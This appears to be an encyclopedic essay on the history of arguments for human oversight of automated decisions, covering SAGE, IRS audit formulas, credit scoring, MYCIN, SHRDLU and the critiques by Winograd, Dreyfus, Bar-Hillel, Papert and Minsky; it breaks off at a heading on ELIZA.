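# Human control over automated decision-making: the early arguments for transparency and oversight

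## What was being handed to computers, 1950–1990

An automated decision is a choice about what to do, or about a person, that a computer produces and that takes effect with little or no human judgment. From the 1950s on, armed forces, lenders and tax offices relied on computers for all or large parts of such choices, and by 1990 the practice was ordinary. During this period, a small number of mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers argued about where it should stop. Critics held that some decisions should never be left to a computer, or only under certain conditions. One condition was transparency, meaning that outsiders can check the data, rules and reasons behind a decision. Another was a human in the loop, a person who must approve the decision, or can change it, before it takes effect. Their opponents thought a computer should make the decision if it had a better record than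 the humans it replaced.

Most of the work handed to computers was fairly dull, such as plotting aircraft, ranking tax returns and checking whether a cardholder could pay for a purchase. Computers rarely took over the whole decision, so it matters in each case which part they handled.

### Bombers, tax returns, credit cards, infections

Air defence came first. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a network of radars and computers that the US Air Force set up to defend against Soviet bombers. Speed was the reason for the system. In an Air Force film transcribed by the Computer History Museum (2017), the narrator warns that a mass raid could arrive before anyone had worked out the bombers' tracks. According to *The SAGE Story*, a history by MITRE, which engineered the system, work began in 1951, full deployment came in 1963, and the system cost more than the Manhattan Project. The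 sector around Grand Forks, North Dakota, switched to SAGE on 15 December 1959, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Each sector had a direction centre with a computer containing almost 60,000 vacuum tubes. *Sage*, a paper by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, three of the system's builders, explains that the computer's 75,000-instruction program tracked aircraft and guided weapons automatically, while more than a hundred officers and airmen ran the sector, most of them from consoles. The builders thought people were better at identifying aircraft and committing weapons against them, so they left both jobs to the officers and airmen. FAS, however, lists target assignment among the automated tasks. The builders are the more reliable source on the design, but the two accounts are consistent if the computer matched weapons to targets and an officer then gave the order.

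The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) divided the work between computers and staff differently. *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects and Audits Individual Income Tax Returns*, testimony to Congress by the General Accounting Office (1976), describes the method. The IRS audited a random sample of returns in depth and used the results to derive formulas that gave weights to features of a return. A computer then scored every individual return. A higher score meant that an audit was more likely to change the tax due. Returns above a national cutoff went into a pool, and a district office that ordered 500 returns of a given class received the 500 with the highest scores. Staff called classifiers reviewed these and removed the ones with an innocent explanation, such as a large deduction with the paperwork attached. In fiscal year 1975, this system selected 69 percent of the returns that district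 offices audited, which works out to roughly 1.3 million.

A person looked at every return that the formula flagged. Returns below the cutoff went unexamined because of their score alone, unless something else drew attention to them. Even above the cutoff, it is hard to know how useful the human check was, because the General Accounting Office found that earlier evaluations of the system had virtually ignored the classifiers, the people who did the checking.

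Lenders went further. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), large stores and finance companies took up credit scoring in the late 1950s, and most of the biggest American banks, finance companies and card issuers used it by the end of the 1970s. Under credit scoring, the answer to an application follows mechanically from a statistical score. American Express later added a different sort of program, the Authorizer's Assistant, to handle doubtful charges referred by its existing authorisation computer. It was in use across the United States from November 1989. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the example of a usually prudent spender who suddenly wants to buy a $5,000 Oriental rug. The program settled some of these cases by itself and sent the rest to an employee with a recommendation. *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and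 Lawson, 1992) describes a sister program of 1991 that reviewed risky accounts. If volumes ran unexpectedly high, a manager could use a control panel to let the program resolve more kinds of case without human intervention.

The medical example is MYCIN, a program that a group at Stanford University began in 1972 to help physicians choose drugs for bacterial infections. In its grant application of October 1973, reproduced in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the group promised only "consultative advice", and the physician still wrote the prescription. The group had first planned a program that would check prescriptions and issue warnings, but switched to consultation partly because the first plan meant linking three separate Stanford computers. The advice was useful because doctors often have to prescribe before the laboratory has identified the bacteria, and few specialise in infections.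 *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) reports that experts in a preliminary evaluation found 75 percent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable.

### Formulas, conversations and rules

The tax office and the credit scorers used numerical models. A numerical model represents a case as a list of numbers and combines them by a formula, in the simplest form

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

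where each $x$ is a feature of the case (income, say, or the number of late payments), each $w$ is a weight, and a score $s$ on the right side of a cutoff gets the loan or escapes the audit. The weights come from past cases. A traditional rule of thumb in lending, the Federal Reserve notes, asks for at least 1,500 loans that went bad before anyone estimates a model. Loan officers often work with hurdles and may reject an applicant who fails at one of them without looking at the rest, whereas in a formula strength in one place can make up for weakness in another. The formula also treats identical applications identically, which loan officers do not. What it lacks is any reason for a weight beyond the statistics.

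In *Thinking Machines*, a 1991 book chapter, Terry Winograd recalls that researchers also hoped to calculate the results of different policies using mathematical models of whole social and political systems. He grants that such techniques work for scheduling delivery vehicles or controlling a refinery. But he thinks that on the broader problems, the simplifications required by the mathematics made the results accurate about the model but meaningless in the world.

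Conversational programs answered typed sentences with typed sentences. The best known was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. These programs made almost no decisions about people, but they were relevant because a program that answers in English appears to understand it, and much of the dispute was about whether any program did. As late as 1991, Winograd judged that nobody had built a program able to converse on everyday topics.

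MYCIN and the Authorizer's Assistant were expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from stored facts and if-then rules taken from specialists. Commercial hopes for expert systems were high in the 1980s. Time magazine estimated, without giving a source, that 1,000 to 3,000 were in daily use, up from barely a handful eighteen months earlier. Winograd saw a few isolated successes among many prototypes and feasibility studies. Much of the argument over delegation (giving a computer the authority to decide, rather than using it to calculate or advise) was about these programs.

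### How a rule fires

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules, and the inference engine is the general machinery that applies them. Winograd reprints a miniature knowledge base from a textbook by Donald Waterman, with two facts and two rules in it. The facts are that tank 23 contains sulfuric acid and that a portable power saw injured the plaintiff. The first rule runs: "If the sulfate ion test is positive, the spill material is sulfuric acid." By the second, if the plaintiff used the product negligently, the theory of contributory negligence applies. (That is the legal doctrine under which injured people's own carelessness can defeat their claim.)

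As they stand, these facts set off neither rule. Suppose, then, that a chemist tests a puddle on the factory floor and types in that the sulfate test came out positive. What happens next is the cycle that Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, set out for programs of this type:

1. The engine compares the conditions of the rules with the contents of the store until it finds a match. Here the condition of the acid rule matches the chemist's entry.
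2. The rule "fires": the engine carries out its second half.
3. The store now holds a new fact, that the spill is sulfuric acid.
4. The engine starts again with the enlarged store, and the new fact may satisfy the condition of some other rule.

The fourth step lets the method produce instructions about things for which nobody wrote a specific rule. Suppose a third rule were added to Waterman's pair: if a spill and a tank contain the same substance, inspect the tank. The new fact and the old fact about tank 23 would together satisfy this rule, and the output would be an instruction to inspect tank 23.

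MYCIN mostly ran the chain in the other direction. It started from a goal, such as the identity of an organism, found the rules that would establish it, and worked back to the data those rules needed, prompting the physician for any that were missing. It also gave each fact a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly the evidence confirmed it, so it might record an organism as *E. coli* at 0.8. Because each step used a readable rule, the program could display the rule behind a question or a conclusion. People in the field used "explanation" to mean this kind of account of why a system reached a particular result, which a credit score did not provide.

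In the case of the plaintiff and the saw, a lawyer deciding whether somebody was negligent will ask many questions, such as whether the plaintiff had taken off the guard, whether the manual warned against it, and whether anyone reads the manual. Winograd points out that the program checks only whether an expression of the form "Negligent(x)" is in its store, or whether the store satisfies the conditions of some rule ending in "then Negligent(x)". The word "Negligent" is there for human readers, and the program would run exactly as before if "G47" replaced it throughout. Davis and King illustrate the cycle with meaningless symbols. One rule finds XX in the store and adds CC and DD, then a second rule finds DD, along with an expression that begins with EE, and adds BB.

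Adding more rules helps, up to a point. *Evaluating Civil Claims* (Waterman and Peterson, 1985) presents a sizeable program that models how lawyers and insurance adjusters settle product-liability claims, and concludes that if-then rules can capture much of the richness and flexibility of legal reasoning. A rule can, for example, derive negligence from the removal of a guard and the presence of a clear warning. But "clear" is also a symbol, and the chain of rules eventually ends at an entry typed in by a person, who has already done the interpreting outside the program.

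The builders of these systems knew that their rules were rough. Each rule holds only in some situations (dissolved Epsom salts also give a positive sulfate test), and nobody writing a single rule can foresee how the rules will act in combination. Winograd describes the builders as asking only whether the output as a whole was appropriate, not whether each rule was true. This left open how the programs would behave in situations that nobody had tried, where they tended to fail, a weakness known as brittleness.

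### Calculating, advising, deciding

Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought the dispute over whether a program like this decides anything required distinguishing two senses of the word. In the narrow sense, making a decision is just selecting a course of action, as when somebody picks a card for a conjuror. In the broad sense, it means investigating the possible courses of action, weighing them, and selecting one on that basis. A sceptic can then say that computers decide only in the narrow sense, as a tossed coin does.

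Moor answered with the example of Arthur Samuel's checkers program. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a polynomial whose terms stood for features of the board. It adjusted the weights by playing many games, until it beat a champion. Moor argued that the program makes decisions in the broad sense, because it finds the available moves, evaluates them and chooses one based on the result. He didn't think its use of a polynomial ruled this out, since a human player could use the same one, only more slowly. Nor did he think its lack of consciousness did, since people make complicated driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. His argument seems right about checkers. It applies less easily to the power saw case, because the rules of checkers fix the legal moves and the meaning of a win in advance, while most of the work in a negligence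 case is deciding which facts count.

A further objection is that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do so. Moor replied that this confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Many people may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to do so. Unlike ability, which belongs to the decision maker, power is granted by other people, who can also grant it to a machine.

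That distinction separates the three uses of a computer fairly cleanly. A computer calculates when it produces a result without saying what anyone should do about it. It advises when it recommends an action that somebody else may reject, and it decides when its output takes effect. In Moor's example of how easily people confuse these uses, a company announces that the computer has decided on a 20 percent layoff, when the computer has only listed the fifth of the staff with the least seniority.

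Whether a program advises or decides depends on how people use it, not on its rules. The American Express manager at the control panel changed which cases the program decided and which it only advised on, without rewriting a rule. The programs with the most ability in Moor's sense were also not necessarily the ones with the most power. MYCIN gathered evidence, weighed it and could explain its conclusions, but it had no power over any patient. The tax formula only added up weights, yet its result was final when the total fell below the cutoff.

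The five people whose arguments matter most here approached computers differently. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned in 1960 that a machine may act too fast for its users to see what it is doing and stop it. Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, came to think that computers might well be able to do a judge's or a psychiatrist's work in some cases, but that, in words Moor quotes, "they ought not be given such tasks". Winograd became known in artificial intelligence for a program that took typed English orders about toy blocks, and later rejected the assumptions behind it. Fernando Flores, an engineer who had been a minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile, wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) with Winograd and contributed the idea that people make commitments by speaking, as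 in a promise. Moor wanted each use of computers judged on evidence, and would have barred them only from choosing our basic goals and values.

Weizenbaum and Moor could have agreed on every fact about MYCIN, including the 75 percent figure, and still disagreed about whether it should ever prescribe, because a good enough record might have persuaded Moor but no record would have persuaded Weizenbaum. All five disagree about what must be true of a machine before it may decide, and that question has to be answered before the facts about any particular program can settle much.

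## Winograd's argument: programs miss the situation they decide about

Winograd objected to letting programs make decisions because a program works from a description of a situation and has no access to anything the description leaves out. He reached this view after writing a program that seemed to its admirers to show the opposite.

### SHRDLU and its blocks

The program was SHRDLU, which Winograd described in the journal *Cognitive Psychology* in 1972. It conversed in typed English about a tabletop holding coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and moved these objects on request with a simulated robot hand on a display screen. *Winograd's SHRDLU*, a set of notes on the program, reproduces a sample conversation and an admirer's verdict that SHRDLU "really understands this world".

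SHRDLU's main advance was in how its parts worked together. The program looked up the words of a sentence in a dictionary and passed them to a grammar, which tried to group them into units such as "the red block". The grammar then called routines that dealt with meaning, which could consult a deductive system holding the facts about the table. If a unit made no sense, the grammar tried another grouping. In "I rode down the street in a car", the grammar may first treat "the street in a car" as one unit. The meaning routines reject a street that is in a car, so the grammar looks for another reading, in which the riding is done in the car. SHRDLU got its results by using grammar and meaning together, at a time when many linguists studied grammar apart from meaning.

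The sample conversation is still impressive. Told to grasp "the pyramid" when there were three, the program replied that it did not understand which one. Later, just after listing the contents of the box, it took "the pyramid" in a question to mean the one in the box. When the user asked how many things were on top of green cubes, it asked whether that meant directly on the surface or anywhere above. It also kept track of its goals, so the user could repeatedly type "why did you do that?" and trace them from clearing off a red cube up to building a stack, which the program said it did "because you asked me to do it".

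This worked because the blocks existed only in a simulation, so Winograd could write down everything about the table that mattered. The program contained very little about the meaning of words from outside the blocks' world. At one point the user says that the blue pyramid is "mine", and then claims to own nothing that supports a pyramid. The program correctly infers that the user does not own the box, because the box supports a pyramid. But it infers nothing else from ownership in the conversation. A person told that a block was somebody's property would know that it could be sold, lent or stolen.

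The notes also list ambiguous sentences that aren't about blocks. In one pair, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. (Pairs like this, called Winograd schemas, were later used to test language programs.) Readers take "they" to mean the councillors in the first version and the demonstrators in the second, without noticing the switch, because they know roughly what councils worry about and what demonstrators want. A programmer could add a rule for this pair, but the next sentence might be about a landlord and a tenant, and knowing about blocks wouldn't help with either.

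Winograd later criticized *The Society of Mind*, in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, extended his explanation of stacking blocks to people. Minsky starts with simple program fragments that he calls agents, such as BUILDER, which stacks toy blocks. In a later chapter, BUILDER and another agent, WRECKER, bargain with each other in ordinary English. Winograd pointed out that Minsky had slipped from something programmers could build to something nobody knew how to build. He called it an almost childish leap of faith to expect explanations that work for stacking blocks to work also for conflict, genius and freedom of will.

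### The box in the pen

Researchers on machine translation had met the same difficulty more than ten years before SHRDLU. Warren Weaver's 1949 memorandum, which started much of their work, suggested that the meaning of an ambiguous word becomes clear from enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, answered with a children's story. Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." Every reader of English understands that "pen" here means a playpen, not a writing pen, because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. The neighbouring words don't supply that knowledge.

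He made the same point more briefly with a second example. A program might have a rule that "pen" near "inkstand" means the writing tool. The rule works for "The pen was in the inkstand" but fails for "The inkstand was in the pen", although the two sentences contain the same words.

Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could handle the toy box example, except by some trick that would fail on the next example. His colleagues usually replied that somebody should give the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and even that would not be enough. Somebody who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them.

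This last step is weaker than the rest. Bar-Hillel admitted that a machine might make the same inferences, and objected only that nobody had seriously proposed how. That objection describes the state of research in 1960 and doesn't justify the word "imaginable". His examples do show that a dictionary, a grammar and a count of nearby words leave out something every reader uses.

He accepted that such sentences might be rare in scientific papers, but concluded that as long as they occurred at all, a translation service would need a human editor to go over the output if it was to match human quality. He also warned about the special glossaries that made programs look good on technical texts. If a Russian word nearly always has one meaning in chemistry, the program will also use that meaning in the exceptional case, and the resulting sentence may make perfect sense but be wrong. An editor who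 sees only the English then has no reason to correct it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took Bar-Hillel's argument well beyond translation. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had recruited him to evaluate its research on artificial intelligence (Brey, 2001), and he responded with a very hostile paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). In it, he argued that people get by with meanings that are only as exact as the task requires. "Stand near me" can mean anything from pressing up against someone to standing a mile away, depending on whether the speaker is addressing a child in a crowd or a fellow scientist at Los Alamos.

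Dreyfus's best example for decisions is a bet on a horse race. A computer can take account of the horse's age, its jockey and its past performance. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may just have had a fight with the owner, and such facts sometimes decide the race. A program that examined every possibly relevant fact would never finish, while one that considered only a fixed list would sometimes lose to an intelligent human, who keeps unusual possibilities at the edge of awareness without going through them. Dreyfus saw two similar problems. If a second program is to select the relevant facts for the first, it needs a third to determine what counts as relevant. And if the meaning of each word depends on the context, which itself consists of words, a machine that must fix every meaning exactly cannot start.

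Dreyfus supported this with an example from a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had written to solve logic problems. To let it plan, they divided its twelve rules for rewriting formulas into eight essential ones, such as replacing "P or P" with "P", and four inessential ones, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program could then sketch a solution with the essential rules and fill in the rest. The method was sensible, but the programmers had divided the rules themselves before the program ran, and Dreyfus thought that seeing what was essential was the part of the job that took intelligence.

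### Gaps of anticipation

Winograd set out the general case in *Thinking Machines: Can There Be? Are We?*, which grew out of a Stanford conference. According to *16.023 read it tonight*, a notice on the Humanist mailing list, the conference took place in April 1987 and the volume was printed in 1991. By then the programs were expert systems, and companies and governments wanted them for air traffic control, nuclear power plants and weapons. Winograd predicted they were almost certain to fail "in just those cases where their success is most critical". He thought their brittleness came directly from building them out of rules, and that better engineering would therefore not fix it.

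Winograd called one cause "gaps of anticipation." The person who writes rules for acid spills may not consider rain leaking into the building, a power failure, or a mislabeled bottle. Suppose rain leaks through the roof and soaks a sack of Epsom salts. The sulfate test comes out positive, so Waterman's rule identifies the puddle as sulfuric acid, and another rule may send someone to inspect tank 23, whereas a chemist in the room would notice the hole in the roof.

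Builders of expert systems replied that they hoped, with enough rules, that rules written for different circumstances would together handle one nobody had thought about. Winograd partly agreed. A conventional program stops or crashes when it meets an unplanned combination of circumstances, while a rule-based program carries on and may well get it right. But it may also produce nonsense just as fluently, and the fault is then difficult to repair because it often lies in a chance combination of rules. Those rules are quite useful elsewhere, so changing any of them does harm in other cases.

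Winograd applied this argument to a power plant. Suppose a component fails while the emergency system is undergoing its periodic test and the backup is out of order. An expert system can't fall asleep as a human operator might, but the engineer who wrote its rules, perhaps years before, may never have thought of this combination of events. The response still depends on human judgment, but that judgment is now hidden in the rules and can't adapt to what is happening.

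Winograd's only figures are for CADUCEUS, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine. It contained profiles of 500 diseases and 350 variations on them, several thousand symptoms, and 6,500 rules relating the symptoms to one another. After fifteen years of development it was not on the market. According to what he calls "one report", it gave the correct diagnosis in only 75 percent of its test cases, which its developers had carefully selected. Jack Myers, the physician behind it, believed that adding another 50 diseases would make it workable.

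These numbers are less damaging than they look. Winograd does not give the score of doctors on the same cases, and hard cases might defeat a good many doctors. Nor does he separate the failures due to a disease missing from the program, which Myers could fix, from failures due to a circumstance that no rule covered. Fifty diseases would have enlarged the list by a tenth. If missing diseases caused most of the errors, that might have helped quite a lot. The figures do show that 6,500 rules and fifteen years had not produced a dependable diagnostician even on selected cases. (MYCIN's 75 percent measured experts' approval of its advice, so the two figures are not comparable.)

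The computer scientist Peter Denning took up Winograd's argument the following year and gave a better example of a gap. *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems* (Denning, 1988) imagines a diagnostic program designed before anyone understood the immune system. The program could not have recognised diseases of immunity. Doctors could not have recognised them at first either, and Denning says that much of a program's blindness comes from its designers' own blindness and can't be avoided. But medical researchers could notice that something did not fit and look for an explanation, while the program would keep sorting patients into the diseases it had been designed to recognise.

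### "Is the patient eating?"

Winograd thought that even if a designer could foresee every situation, the program would still suffer from what he called the blindness of representation. A representation is the set of symbols or numbers that stands for a situation inside a program. The program's rules do not settle what a symbol such as "Negligent(x)" means on a given occasion.

Winograd gives the example of a doctor who asks a nurse, "Is the patient eating?" If they are about to examine the patient, the doctor wants to know whether she has food in her mouth at that moment. If she is in hospital for anorexia and the doctor is checking on the treatment, the question is whether she has eaten some minimal amount in the past day. If she has recently had surgery, the question is whether she has taken any nutrition by mouth. The nurse will normally give the right sort of answer in each case, usually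 without noticing that the question could have meant something else.

A medical expert system would have a symbol such as EATING(x) and a number of rules that use it. One rule might be that if the patient is eating, the examination should wait. Another, by a different author, might be that if an anorexia patient is eating, her treatment is working. Suppose a nurse sees an anorexia patient chewing a piece of toast, her first food in two days, and types in that she is eating. The program applies both rules correctly, and concludes rightly that the examination should wait but wrongly that the treatment is working. The nurse told the truth and both rules are reasonable, but the two authors meant different things by "eating".

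The natural fix is to use more precise terms. Winograd considers "Currently Dining" and "Taking Solids", and a rule that "Eating" means "Currently Dining" in a context of immediate action. This resolves the toast example, but the program then has to apply the new expressions. It must determine, for instance, whether an examination in an hour's time is a context of immediate action. Somebody can write a rule with a time limit that says it is, but the rule then has to distinguish an examination that food would disturb from one that it would not. Similarly, the program must determine whether "Taking Solids" applies to a patient who swallows some yoghurt and brings it up again.

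Putting a number in the rule doesn't end the need for interpretation either. "At least 500 calories in the past 24 hours" is precise, but somebody has to decide whether calories are what matters for this patient, and whether a feeding tube counts. Each repair works for the cases the programmers had in mind, but depends on an interpretation that isn't in the program.

People can answer the doctor, so they must stop this regress somehow. Winograd argues that they rely on a background, the unstated knowledge and purposes that speakers share. The nurse, for example, knows why the doctor is asking. Winograd adds that anyone who says "the patient is eating" commits to explaining what they meant if it turns out to matter. Dreyfus had argued more or less the same thing about "stand near me", but Winograd locates the problem in a particular line of a particular kind of program.

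The regress shows that no list of definitions can guarantee the right reading in every case. A hospital can still stop at definitions that are good enough, as hospitals do whenever they print a form. How often such definitions mislead is an empirical question, and Winograd gives no figures on it.

Some researchers thought the answer was to put the background itself into the machine. Douglas Lenat had started to encode "all the world's knowledge down to some level of detail", beginning with about 400 articles from a desk encyclopedia and then hiring a large staff to add "the last 99 percent". Bar-Hillel had called nearly the same project chimerical. Winograd objected that an encyclopedia has a background too, because it is written within a culture and its writers rely on readers to know what counts as a fact and why anyone would want it. Each new article may help in interpreting the others,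 but it also needs interpreting itself. Lenat at least proposed to test whether the help would eventually outweigh the need, which is hard to settle by argument.

### Correct answers to irrelevant problems

The remaining failure, restriction of the domain, follows from the others. If terms must have one fixed meaning, programs will work best where people have already fixed the meanings, as in board games and some technical work. Winograd quotes the computer scientist Anatol Holt, who imagined a brilliant chess move made while the room fills with smoke because the house is on fire. Holt thought "artificial intelligence" would be a natural name for the ability to make such a move, which is good by the rules of chess but ignores the need to leave the house.

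Expert systems get around the restriction by replacing a broad problem with a narrower one that they can solve. This is often harmless and sometimes an improvement. The danger, in Winograd's words, is "correct answers to irrelevant problems", which can arise even when a program gives no orders. He describes medical expert systems that evaluate physicians' work. Such a program can score only the aspects of care that its representation includes. If salaries and promotions depend on the score, doctors will gradually attend more to those aspects and less to everything else. This can happen even if every output is correct and nobody decided that the omitted aspects were unimportant.

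This seems to be the strongest part of the argument as it applies to official decisions, because it does not depend on how well the program works. The American tax office's formula, for instance, may have been very good at finding returns on which an audit would change the tax due, but improving it would not settle whether those are the returns a tax office ought to audit.

### Programs as bureaucrats

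Winograd sums up the weaknesses of expert systems by saying that the techniques of artificial intelligence are to the mind what bureaucracy is to social life. In both, someone replaces judgment with explicit rules, and another person or a machine applies them to cases that whoever wrote them never saw. He borrowed the idea from Ronald Lee, who had described bureaucracies as the most common form of artificial intelligence and meant the comparison to help with designing better office software.

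Winograd's comparison of expert systems to bureaucracy is partly favourable. He draws on the German sociologist Max Weber, who thought bureaucracy technically superior to every other form of organisation for its precision, speed, continuity and low cost. Weber also praised it for keeping love, hatred and other personal feelings out of official business. Winograd accepts that rules make bureaucracy more predictable and manageable than earlier forms of organisation, and he notes that sellers of expert systems promised much the same benefits. Bureaucracy works well in a stable and repetitive world, where clerks can follow rules without interpreting them, and Winograd thought expert systems worked best in the same conditions.

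Winograd draws on James March and Herbert Simon, who studied organisations in the 1950s, to describe the drawbacks of rules. They found that making an organisation's members follow rules makes their behaviour predictable but also rigid, and causes trouble with clients whose cases do not fit. Winograd enjoyed the irony that Simon also helped found artificial intelligence and, with Newell, held that a machine following rules could adapt to the demands of its environment.

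He adds that real offices need more than their official rules to keep running. Sociologists after Weber described the informal arrangements and unspoken skill that organisations also depend on. The classifiers who checked the tax formula's selections did this kind of work. A program that contains only the official rules lacks what these people contribute. Winograd also worried that "That's what the knowledge base says" would become an excuse, like a clerk's "I just follow the rules", and that nobody would be responsible for the decision.

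The comparison can also favour delegation. Winograd's examples are mostly doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose work depends on seeing what makes sense in a case. But many of the decisions that governments and lenders handed to computers had previously belonged to clerks, whose employers wanted them to apply rules without using much judgment. Replacing a rigid clerk with an equally rigid program may save a great deal of time and lose little, though it can remove the occasional clerk who sees that a case is odd and takes it to a supervisor. Winograd's argument therefore counts more against automating offices where clerks often did this. How often they did varies a lot between offices, and few will have measured it.

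### Papert and Minsky reply

Two of the best answers to this line of argument came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and both predate Winograd's paper. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked there with Minsky, wrote a long and very angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), in which he accuses Dreyfus of two recurring mistakes.

Papert accused Dreyfus of what he called the superhuman human fallacy. Dreyfus had complained that a program which ignores some facts about a horse race will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. But so will any human who is not superhumanly quick and well informed. Nobody at the track knows about the goldenrod, the quarrel and every other relevant fact. Dreyfus had even conceded in passing that a program restricted to the usual facts might do "better than an average handicapper". This concession matters more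 than the goldenrod example to somebody deciding whether to let a program place the bets. The program needs to beat the person who would otherwise do the job, and it may do so while missing things that some other person would have caught.

The other mistake was the unthinkable fallacy, declaring a procedure impossible because one can't think how to carry it out. Papert's target here was the circle in which each word needs the context and the context needs each word. He answered with a pair of equations:

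$$x + y = 101, \qquad x - y = 99$$

In each equation, finding $x$ requires knowing $y$, and finding $y$ requires knowing $x$. Dreyfus's reasoning implies that nobody could solve them, but a schoolchild can work out that $x$ is 100 and $y$ is 1. Papert also described a program by Adolfo Guzman that divided a line drawing of a scene into separate solid objects. A place where one edge meets another to form a T is ambiguous on its own, but Guzman's program combined many such clues to interpret the whole drawing.

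The equations do resolve the circularity as a matter of logic, but they help less with the horse race. Whoever set up the equations had already specified that there are two unknowns and that only these two equations bear on them, and Guzman's program was written for scenes of solid objects. For a race, or a patient, the open question is which facts belong in the problem. Papert didn't claim to have solved this. He agreed that resolving ambiguity in speech, vision and text was a serious practical problem, and said only that Dreyfus had not shown where the difficulty lay.

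Papert also had a good explanation for the failures that Dreyfus collected. If intelligence depends mostly on having a great deal of knowledge, we should expect small experiments by one or two people to do badly. Papert asked whether a program plays poor chess "because it is a computer or because it is an ignorant computer". A chess game gave him some support. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and soon afterwards Papert arranged a game between him and a program by Richard Greenblatt, which won easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but his paper used the poor state of chess programs to argue that a general limit was near, and to that extent the game counted against him. It didn't count against Bar-Hillel or, later, Winograd, since both would expect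 programs to do well in a closed domain like chess.

Minsky, in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), approached the problem through the meaning of words. He agreed that a machine with one rigid definition for each word could not understand anything, but added that a person couldn't either. His example is the number three. A child can recognise three things by counting them, by matching them one to one with a standard set, or by seeing them as a pair and one more. None of these methods is the real meaning of "three", but they support one another, and if one fails the child can switch to another. Minsky accepted circular definitions because each part of a network can lend some meaning to the rest. On this view, Winograd's regress is not a threat, because understanding doesn't require a bottom level of terms that interpret themselves.

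Minsky also denied that programmers must foresee every situation. A rule such as "if you're on the wrong side of a door, go through it" applies whenever its condition holds, and its author need not know when that will be. He was right, and this explains why expert systems could surprise their builders. Winograd objected that the rule still applies when going through the door is a bad idea.

The network of meanings is the more interesting reply, because a program with several senses of "eating" could in principle try another when the first did not work. But Minsky's account relies on the thinker getting stuck and then looking for a different way, as a child can do because she knows when she has lost count. The program that took a piece of toast as evidence of successful treatment did not get stuck. It reached a conclusion and reported it. A network of meanings would therefore help only if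 the program could notice a wrong result without first getting stuck, and for this it would need to know what the result was for.

### Which steps depend on hand-written rules

Winograd wrote that if a brain is a physical device, then in one sense machines can obviously think, and computer research has nothing to add to the matter. He was sceptical about machines that apply rules to symbols. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) contrasts this approach, which relied on logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, with a rival that went back to early models of nerve cells, relied on statistics and took learning as its model. Winograd remarks that the problems of blindness and domain limitation "need not apply" to a system that has developed through situated experience, that is, by acting in an environment instead of working from a programmer's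 description of one.

Denning thought this was already happening. A designer who wants a robot to hit baseballs will think first of sensors, trajectories and rules for the swing. A player might say of a home run that the ball was just hanging in the air. That description is useless for writing rules, but it suggests another design, in which the robot swings at many pitches, watches the results and builds up experience. Denning reports that speech recognition researchers had failed to write rules connecting sounds to text, but were making progress with programs that learned from examples.

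It therefore matters which parts of the argument depend on hand-written rules. The gaps of anticipation, as Winograd explains them, clearly do. A learning system can learn to handle a situation that nobody foresaw. But it can learn only from the cases it was trained on, and if none of them involved a leaking roof, it may well mistake the wet Epsom salts for acid too. The gap is then in the training cases instead of the designer's foresight, and it might be much smaller, since a large record of cases will contain many things that no designer would think of.

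Winograd applies the blindness of representation to every symbolic representation, including numbers, and not just to rules. Learning alone does not remove it. A credit-scoring formula learns from past loans, but people chose which facts about each borrower to record, so the formula can't account for missed payments explained by something else. Winograd saw the same risk in the neural networks of his day, most of which started from a fairly simple representation their designers had chosen. He therefore exempts only systems that form their own distinctions through experience, not every system that learns.

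A program's domain is restricted partly because the program needs fixed meanings, and a system that handled meanings flexibly would escape that part of the restriction. The rest depends on what information reaches the program. A chess program that had taught itself to play would still ignore the smoke unless it had some way to detect it and some reason to respond. A person who decides from a file has the same limitation. A loan officer in another city can't see that a borrower's factory has closed, though the officer, unlike a formula, can telephone and ask.

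Winograd does not estimate how often any kind of system fails. He has good reasons to expect errors when a case is unusual, when a word's meaning depends on the purpose it is used for, and when the deciding fact is not in the record. But he has almost no evidence of how common such errors are, or of how well people handle the same cases. His argument is therefore much more worrying for a nuclear plant, where one unforeseen combination of events may cause a catastrophe, than for choosing tax returns to audit, where most mistakes are small and a taxpayer can dispute them. The exemption is also vague, because Winograd does not explain how much experience, or what kind, would count as situated. This makes it hard to say whether the exemption covers language models, which learn mainly from enormous quantities of text that people wrote for one another.

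## The argument that only people can be responsible for a decision

Joseph Weizenbaum held that it is wrong to give some decisions to a computer even if it gets them right. Better programs therefore could not overcome his objection, though they could resolve much of Winograd's complaint about missing context. Winograd and Fernando Flores came to a similar conclusion from the theory of language. They held that someone has to take responsibility for a decision, as for a promise, and that a machine can't do this.

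### ELIZA and the people who talked to it

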